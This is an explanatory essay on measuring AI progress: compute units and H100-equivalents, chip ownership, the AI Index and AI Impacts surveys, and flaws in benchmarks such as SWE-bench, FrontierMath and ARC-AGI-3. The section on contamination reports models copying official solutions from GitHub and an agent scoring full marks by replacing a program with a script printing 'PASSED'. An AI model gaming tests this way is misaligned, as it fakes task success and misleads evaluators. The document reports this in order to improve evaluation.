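# Monitoring AI progress and measuring the world's computing capacity

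## What is counted and in which units

Monitoring AI progress means measuring what AI systems can do and how much goes into building and running them. University groups, non-profit institutes, government bodies and commercial analysts do most of this work from outside the companies involved. AI developers publish many test scores for their own models, but they rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, as the research institute Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Users* (2026). Outsiders therefore run their own tests and estimate the hardware from indirect evidence such as spending and electric power.

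Monitoring of AI progress covers capabilities, inputs and effects. Capabilities are the tasks a system can carry out and how reliably it does so. Inputs are the chips, electricity, money, data and research work that developers use. Effects are what happens once people use the systems, such as accidents or changes in employment or company revenue. These can change independently. A company may double its chips and still have no better model a year later, and a very capable model has few effects while hardly anyone uses it.

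Computing capacity gets more attention than the other inputs because it is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large-scale AI often needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power, whereas people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models. They also write that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify, which is true for a data centre's operator but much less so for anyone else. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed, over several years, the electric power of the data centres it uses. Even so, the upper end of the 90% range for its chips in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is about 75% above the lower end.

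Forecasters want to compare capabilities with inputs because past test results alone don't explain why a trend should continue. If growing hardware drove the improvement, slower hardware growth should slow the improvement too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies this reasoning to the "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Time horizon and computing power both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, training compute and better algorithms both lengthen the horizon, and spending on compute also yields better algorithms, so horizon growth has to be proportional to compute growth. Under OpenAI's own projection of its future compute, systems in the model reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than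 they would if the past trend continued.

The seven-year figure depends heavily on the model, which assumes that AI systems cannot enter a runaway by improving their own software without more hardware. The paper describes its experimental support as limited. Also, the two quantities both rose steadily for six years, which is consistent with many possible relationships between them. Still, the exercise gives an idea of how far a change in the hardware figure alone can shift a forecast.

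### Benchmarks, indices and trackers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. An index can be one number that combines many measurements, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges scores from several benchmarks. It can also be a regular report that gathers many indicators without merging them, like Stanford University's AI Index. A tracker is a dataset or page that its maintainers update as new models, chips or buildings appear. Epoch AI keeps one that covers more than 3,200 AI models going back to 1950. It includes the amount of calculation used to train each model where Epoch AI can find or estimate it.

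A handful of organisations produce most of the public figures:

- Epoch AI, an independent non-profit founded in 2021, publishes benchmark results and estimates of chips, data centres and training runs.
- METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures time horizons.
- The AI Index is an annual report from Stanford that compiles data from many outside sources.
- AI Impacts is a small research group known for its surveys of AI researchers.
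- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
- SemiAnalysis and Omdia are commercial research firms that sell detailed chip data and make some of it public.

Epoch AI uses the public part of the commercial firms' work, and the AI Index cites Epoch AI, so two reports with the same number may rely on a single estimate.

### Operations, precision and the H100-equivalent

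A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine can do each second. "Compute" is used for both, which causes confusion because FLOP measure an amount of work and FLOP/s measures a speed. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster running at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, to do that much work.

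Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) a computer uses to store each number. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding. In 32 bits, a computer stores π as about 3.1415927, and in 16 bits (the common FP16 format) as 3.140625. Chips use two 8-bit formats, which Nvidia (2022) described when it announced its H100 chip. In one of them, which has three bits for the digits after the first, the nearest value to π is 3.25. Neural networks tolerate a surprising amount of this rounding, and going from 16 to 8 bits halves the storage and doubles the number of operations per second. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that measured 8-bit performance on this generation of chips is nearly twice the 16-bit figure.

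The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, is the common yardstick for AI hardware. The table takes the chip's speeds from Nvidia's current specification and multiplies them by 400,000 chips. One teraFLOP/s is 10¹² operations a second.

| Number format | Printed figure per H100 (teraFLOP/s) | Dense figure per H100 (teraFLOP/s) | 400,000 H100s, dense (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
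| 8-bit (FP8) | 3,958 | 1,979 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 16-bit (FP16, BF16) | 1,979 | 989 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ |
| TF32 | 989 | 495 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Ordinary 32-bit (FP32) | 67 | 67 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ |

The "printed" and "dense" figures differ because Nvidia's starred figures assume sparsity, in which the chip skips numbers that the programmer has arranged to be zero. "Dense" means that the chip does all the multiplications. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a reference page for users of a German academic computing service, says to halve the starred values to get the figures without sparsity. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on computer hardware, gets the same result from the chip's design. An H100 has 528 tensor cores (circuits built for multiplying grids of numbers), each of which does 1,024 16-bit operations per clock tick. At 1.83 billion ticks a second, that comes to 989 teraFLOP/s. Sparsity doubles the rating,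 but, as Lockwood notes in *peak FLOPS*, the chip does no more arithmetic than before.

The figure 1,979 is both the H100's dense speed at 8 bits and its sparse speed at 16 bits, so a reader who misses the asterisk will overstate its real 16-bit speed by a factor of two. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic does not run on the tensor cores, so the speed falls by a factor of about 15 between 16 and 32 bits, not the factor of two one might expect. TF32 does run on them, but despite its name it keeps fewer digits than a true 32-bit number. The edition of the source also matters a little, because Nvidia's 2022 launch article gave preliminary speeds, such as 60 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits, where the final specification has 67.

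The capacity of the same warehouse of 400,000 chips could be reported as 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s or, with 8-bit numbers and sparsity, as 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, almost sixty times as much. A capacity figure in FLOP/s means very little without a stated precision, and figures from different sources are not worth comparing until the precision of each is known.

The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is an attempt to avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it as a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips.

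H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 × 10¹²)

Google's seventh-generation TPU, the company's own AI chip, does about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, does 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, or 0.315 of an H100. A sample record in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists 147,645 A100s as 46,554 H100e.

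The H100e figure for a chip depends on the numerical precision used for the comparison. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed, or 16-bit speed if the chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. A fleet of chips without 8-bit arithmetic rated at 400,000 H100e would therefore do 8 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 16 bits, twice what the table gives for real H100s. Another Epoch AI estimate compared chips by their 16-bit speed. That method doubles the H100e figure for a chip without 8-bit arithmetic but leaves the A100's unchanged, because the A100 has the same ratio to the H100 at 8 and at 16 bits.

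Companies that disclose their computing capacity often give it as electric power, so watts are the other common unit. Thermal design power is the rated power of the chip alone. It is up to 700 watts for an H100, so up to 280 megawatts for 400,000 of them. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the data centre housing them would draw roughly twice as much, because servers, networking and cooling also need power.

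### Stock and flow, peak and achieved speed

The stock is the hardware in existence at one date, and the flow is what companies sell or install in a period. They are easy to confuse because most estimates of the stock are running totals of a flow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which its author calls more tentative than the institute's standard data, puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Not all of those chips were running. The working stock was about 16 million H100e if chips take three months to get from delivery to operation, and about 12 million if they take six. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year, so the higher figure looks more likely. But Nvidia may book a sale when the chip reaches a server assembler, well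 before it reaches a data centre, which would make the working stock smaller. Retirement matters less for now because sales have grown so fast that most of the stock is young. You et al. do not subtract worn-out Nvidia chips, which they expect to last three to six years.

Whether a forecast looks too high or too low can depend on whether the count covers chips sold or chips in operation. *Compute Forecast*, from the AI 2027 scenario project, projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. That growth rate implies 18 or 19 million at the end of 2025, which is slightly below the 20 million chips sold but above the 12 to 16 million in operation.

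H100e is also a peak figure, the speed at which a chip would run if every circuit were busy all the time. Lockwood notes that the H100-type supercomputers on the Top500 list, which ranks machines by their speed at solving large systems of equations, achieve 55 to 59 teraFLOP/s per chip in 64-bit arithmetic. That is 82% to 88% of the 66.9 peak. The share is high because the problem is regular and engineers tune their machines for it. AI work usually achieves less, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If we assume that the cluster in the Grok 4 example achieved a third of its peak, the work would take six weeks instead of two.

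### Owning, hosting and using

A chip's owner is the company that bought it, its host runs the data centre or cloud service that provides access to it, and its user runs models on it. One company can be all three. Google owns chips, hosts them for customers and lets its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, use some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic are almost entirely users, and rent from hosts such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A chip can also have more than one host, since Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and resells it to its own customers.

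Companies rank differently by the computing capacity they own than by the capacity they use. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, including chips sold but perhaps not yet running, while OpenAI owned almost none. By use, its median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI and about 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory. Meta's figure is lower by this measure because much of its hardware runs the systems that select the posts and advertisements people see. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, some 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Those chips belong under SpaceX in a list of owners and under Anthropic in a list of users, so adding a figure from one list to a figure from the other may count them twice.

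Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the cloud companies' own customers, so it is unclear who should be counted as the user of that computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns it by who pays for the chips. It therefore includes this capacity in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for the chips, but leaves it out of OpenAI's, because OpenAI does not. This choice may change either company's total by 10% to 25%.

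## How the AI Index and AI Impacts compile their figures

The AI Index and AI Impacts have both kept public records of AI progress for about a decade. The AI Index, Stanford's yearly report, covers many subjects, from patents to school policies. AI Impacts instead starts from a question about the future, such as when machines will outperform people at every task, and collects whatever evidence bears on it.

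### The AI Index

The AI Index began within the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), whose expert panels report every five years. Smith (2026) explains in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* that each panel answers 12 standing questions about the technology's advances, dangers and social effects, and compares developments with the previous panel's assessment. This method shows slow change well, but the 2026 report is only the third. The AI Index has tracked the field much more frequently since 2017, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published its ninth edition in April 2026.

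A small staff writes Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) with an 18-person steering committee, co-chaired by Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Most members are academics, but five list a company among their affiliations (Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, AI21 Labs and JPMorgan Chase). Stanford HAI calls the Index independent and points out that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the field's data. Some of its own committee members work for such organisations, though this is not evidence that the figures are biased.

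The 2026 edition of the AI Index has nine chapters, on research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy, and public opinion. Stanford HAI thanks seven suppliers for data: Epoch AI, the software platform GitHub, the professional network LinkedIn, the consultancy McKinsey, and the data firms Lightcast, Quid and Zeki. Other figures come from published research.

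Stanford HAI sometimes qualifies its own figures. For example, it puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but says the comparison probably understates Chinese spending because the Chinese state also invests through guidance funds. It also publishes the raw data and charts online. Readers can use these to redraw a chart, but they have to go to the data's supplier to learn why a particular item was included.

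### The count of notable models in 2025

One of the Index's simplest indicators is the number of notable AI models each country produces. For 2025, the research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. These figures come from Epoch AI's list of notable models as it stood on 12 February 2026. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, on criteria such as whether a model advanced the state of the art, is historically significant or is highly cited. Stanford HAI warns that the list is therefore not a census of all AI models.

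Selection by hand affects recent years most. A model released in December cannot have many citations by February, so it has to qualify in some other way, which is easier for a commercial system with record test scores. This may partly explain why the 2025 list has 87 models from industry and only one from academia. Some academic models from that year could still qualify once other researchers have cited them.

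The count also depends on what Epoch AI treats as a separate model. OpenAI accounts for 19 of the year's entries, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11. Counting successive versions of a product as one model would lower all three numbers, and would probably narrow the American lead, since so many of the American entries come from OpenAI and Google.

Epoch AI keeps adding new and old models, so the totals for past years change from one edition of the Index to the next. Stanford HAI reports 95 notable models for 2025, down from 98 for 2024. By the snapshot date, Epoch AI had had more than thirteen months to complete its 2024 list, but only six weeks to complete its 2025 list. Four late additions to the 2025 list, with none to the 2024 list, would turn the decline into a rise. The drop from 119 models in 2023 is much less likely to disappear this way.

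The country totals also count some models more than once, because Stanford HAI assigns a model to every country where at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution. If six of the 2025 models had both American and Chinese authors, the 50 American and 30 Chinese models would include only 74 different models. The chapter does not give the real overlap.

The counts for the seven places in the country chart add up to 89. Double counting can only raise that sum, so at least six of the 95 models must come from places the chart omits or have no country in the data. The chart lists Hong Kong separately from China, with one model. Stanford HAI counts sectors differently, putting the five collaborations between companies and universities in their own category. If it credited both partners, as it does with countries, industry would have 92 models and academia six.

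These qualifications are in the chapter's text and footnotes, but not in the list of takeaways at the front of the report, which most readers will see first. Stanford HAI writes in that list that the United States produces more "top-tier AI models" and that industry produced over 90% of "notable frontier models". Neither phrase fits Epoch AI's criteria very well, since a model can be notable for its citations or its place in history without being among the most capable. The count is decent evidence that American companies released more of the models that Epoch AI's staff considered important, but it is little evidence of how many good models each country has.

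### AI Impacts and its wiki

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the organisation as a research project, led by Katja Grace, to answer questions about the future of AI that matter for decisions. AI Impacts publishes much of its work on a wiki, with pages on when advanced AI might arrive, how fast the change would be and the arguments for AI risk. Some pages estimate the amount and price of computing hardware.

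The wiki arranges its pages by question, with broad questions at the top and the evidence further down. Under AI timelines, for instance, are predictions of human-level AI, then surveys of AI timelines, then the page on the 2023 survey of researchers. A reader who doubts an answer can follow it down to the data. This takes more effort than looking up a number in the AI Index, but the reasoning is in one place, so the reader doesn't have to reconstruct it from footnotes.

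AI Impacts also sometimes tests how people respond to the reasoning. In 2024 Grace and Nathan Young put ten arguments for existential risk from AI on the wiki. They then ran a survey, which Grace describes as casual on AI Impacts' blog, to see how 500 people responded to reading an argument that AI is risky.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Her team writes individually to every author it can reach who has published at certain leading venues. The first two surveys went to authors at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team pays respondents about $50 each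 to raise the response rate. Before each survey, it asks test respondents to think aloud while they answer, to check whether they understand the questions as intended.

AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. This lets it ask more questions in total and compare the answers of groups given different wordings of the same question. On average, 96% of those who saw a question in 2023 answered it, although some critics have taken the small number of answers to a question as a sign that many people skipped it.

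The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes the sample. The team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, or 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

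The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table's respondent counts come from AI Impacts and its dates from Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents analysed | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
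| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date hardly changed over six years, then moved 12 years closer in one year. The natural explanation is ChatGPT, which appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but AI Impacts also went from two venues to six, so part of the change could come from surveying different people. The move from 2047 to 2042 does not have this problem because the list of venues stayed the same.

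Some respondents receive a list of years and state a probability for each, while others receive probabilities and name the years. Combining their answers into a single date requires statistics, and the choice of method is open to debate. Tom Adamczewski wrote a report on this for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), and in December 2024 Ben Weinstein-Raun published a re-analysis of the 2023 survey on the organisation's blog, with open-source code.

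#### The effect of wording

Respondents in 2024 gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098, 56 years later than their date for HLMI. The gap is strange, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the same gap in the 2023 results bizarre, and asks whether respondents really expect people to have such machines and leave them mostly unused for generations. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definitions and question format explain some of it.

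It would be a mistake to quote 2042 as the date that AI researchers expect, because it is the answer to one particular question. The change over time is better evidence than either date, since AI Impacts has kept the wording of its questions almost identical. The date for full automation of occupations was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. Both dates have moved earlier in each survey since 2022, and the gap between them has shrunk from over a hundred years to 56.

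Surveys by other researchers are harder to compare with the series. Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019 but changed many questions, including the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that these changes limit the comparison.

Wording had a smaller effect on answers to the questions about risk. In 2023 AI Impacts asked different groups three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. Portfolio mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, since a researcher can think that a catastrophe has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

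In 2024 the median answer to the general version of the extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when a few of them change their minds. With the three versions combined, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave an answer of 10% or more. If that share had been two points lower, the combined median would have been below 10%.

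#### Who answers

Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which the organisers of an event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the extinction question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023. Much of the difference is probably because the audience had chosen to attend. The slight change in the question, the use of ranges instead of a free choice of number, and the gap of more than two years may also have contributed.

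Self-selection is also the main objection to AI Impacts' own surveys. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly wrote that a 15% response rate invites bias, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not open the survey. AI Impacts replies that the invitation doesn't mention risk, and that about 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance at the questions on extinction. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and found that their median was 5% as well.

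This last check is the most convincing, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to join a survey to promote their views on it. It can't show what the other 85% think, but it makes it hard to argue that the 5% figure arose because worried researchers were more likely to respond. Grace cites Hamilton (2003), an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The 10% rate in 2024 is therefore about normal for a survey of its size, though lower than the year before.

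Two known gaps in the sample probably make the dates too late. In 2023, people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also likely to be underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. The heads of those companies expect much faster progress than the typical expert does, and their staff may too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. It also notes that experts have no track record in predicting artificial general intelligence, so nobody can check their accuracy.

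### Breadth, timing and sources

The AI Index covers nearly every aspect of AI progress, which makes it useful to a journalist or an official who needs one figure on each of twenty subjects, but leaves its editors with hundreds of figures to keep consistent. In the 2026 edition, the takeaways at the front say that a year's water use for running the GPT-4o model may exceed the drinking water needs of 1.2 million people, while the chapter highlights say 12 million, so one of them must be wrong by a factor of ten. AI Impacts tracks much less but also makes mistakes. Its web page calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, and a few lines later gives 2,778 as the number of respondents to the 2023 survey.

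The choice between a yearly report and a continuously updated page depends on which kind of outdated information is easier to manage. The 2026 edition of the AI Index uses model counts from 12 February. If the next edition also comes out in April, those counts will remain the Index's latest until they are fourteen months old. Dates can also differ within an edition, and the 2026 edition compares the best American and Chinese models as of March. Still, a yearly report has its year on the cover, so a reader can easily see that it is old.

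The only obvious sign that a wiki page has been abandoned is the date of its last update. AI Impacts' old page on the 2022 survey has a notice saying it is out of date and a link to the wiki. The wiki page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is dated 17 August 2023, but the survey it describes took place that October, so someone presumably created the page early and filled it in later. It was last updated in January 2024, before the re-analysis of the same survey. AI Impacts says that most of its work from before 2023 is on the wiki, so its blog and reports are probably the better place to start for newer results.

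Finally, a compiler can collect data or take them from others. Collecting data gives control over the wording and the sample, but it is slow. The answers in the 2024 survey were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and AI had advanced quickly in the meantime. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored various groups' forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. He did not test AI Impacts' respondents, but they might well give an earlier date than 2042 if asked today.

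Taking data from others is faster, and it is the only practical way to fill nine chapters, but the supplier's judgement calls and any mistakes pass into the report. Stanford HAI depends on Epoch AI for both the list of notable models and the amount of computation used to train each one. Where a developer hasn't published that amount, Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware or from the model's design and training data. If neither is possible, it may infer the amount from the model's benchmark scores, by comparison with models whose training it knows more about. These inferred estimates are reasonable for filling gaps in a table, but using them to test whether more training compute leads to better scores would be circular, because they were derived from the scores.

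## Choosing, running and scoring a benchmark

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a system completes. It depends on the model, but also on how the testers chose the tasks, what software they put around the model, how long they let it work and how they marked the result. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models. Much of the evidence comes from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark; SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects; and ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover.

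### Choosing the tasks

Testers can write new tasks or collect existing ones. Collecting takes less effort and the tasks come from real work, but people wrote them for another purpose. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problem reports that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

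The programmers wrote those tests to check their own fixes, so a different but correct fix may fail. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such cases by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 and published them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

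In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in one specific way. For example, the tests for a problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a valid solution that calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, a problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

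The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because a good model often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. This slow progress may have been due to the limits of the test rather than the limits of the models.

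OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%), so OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates differ less than they appear to, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Such tests raise scores, unlike overly strict ones, which lower them. This helps explain how a model could score 80.3% even though about 30% of the tasks are broken.

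Repairing a benchmark takes a lot of skilled work. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published in October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, so the total of 480 repaired or discarded tasks doesn't contradict OpenAI's estimate. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. Whenever they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone.

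Writing new problems doesn't prevent errors either. Professional mathematicians write the FrontierMath problems specifically for the benchmark, but Epoch AI's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, out of an original 350. Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, originally had 50 problems, two of them public, so a single mistake there changes a model's score by about two percentage points. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its grading of one Tier 4 problem and raised the scores of five model versions.

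Even when the tasks are sound, the choice of tasks can change which model scores higher. Dan and colleagues published a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks alongside their full set of 642. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.9% on the full set, compared with 93.2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, but on the Hard subset it scores 58.8%, compared with 88.2% for Sonnet 5.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has been trained on its tasks or answers. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its problems and their solutions are public. For its February audit, OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and its fix from the task's identification number alone.

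If a model can recite material from a benchmark, it has seen that material before, but this doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

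Models can also find the answers during the test. Dan and colleagues report that a leading model copied the official solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them, which lowered its score on the full benchmark by about 16 points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. The revised version cuts off all network access except to the model itself. It also marks each solution on a fresh copy of the system, because an agent could previously get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

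FrontierMath avoids most of this by keeping all but twelve problems private. However, OpenAI funded it and has access to many of the problems, which may give it an advantage over competitors. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a check for this. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the easier tiers, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI has and 55% of the 20 OpenAI doesn't have. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the second is the opposite of what contamination would produce. The check is reassuring, but with so few withheld problems it could easily miss a small advantage.

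Even when a benchmark problem is kept private, published work may contain a shortcut to solving it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

### Setting the harness and the budget

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The table shows scores and total costs on games that the foundation doesn't publish, taken from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra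 on ARC-AGI-3*. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

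The harness mattered far more than the effort setting. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, the model scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, presumably because the model didn't have to work out each game again after every move.

The better figure depends on the purpose. ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between companies, because every model gets the same simple interface. Two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued that its models learn to work with retained reasoning and that its products use it, so a test without it misrepresents them. OpenAI benefits from the higher number, but ARC Prize now reports both, and the higher one is more useful to a customer who wants to know what the product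 can do.

It is a mistake to compare models' scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, against 13.3% without them.

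Changing the harness often changes how models rank, because a better harness doesn't help every model equally. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, ran four models in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding harnesses and found that the same harness helped some models and hurt others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings agree across harnesses, with 1 as full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the second estimate is very imprecise.

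Stronger models may depend less on the harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different harnesses, and a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, high scores have less room to vary. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the harder SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own.

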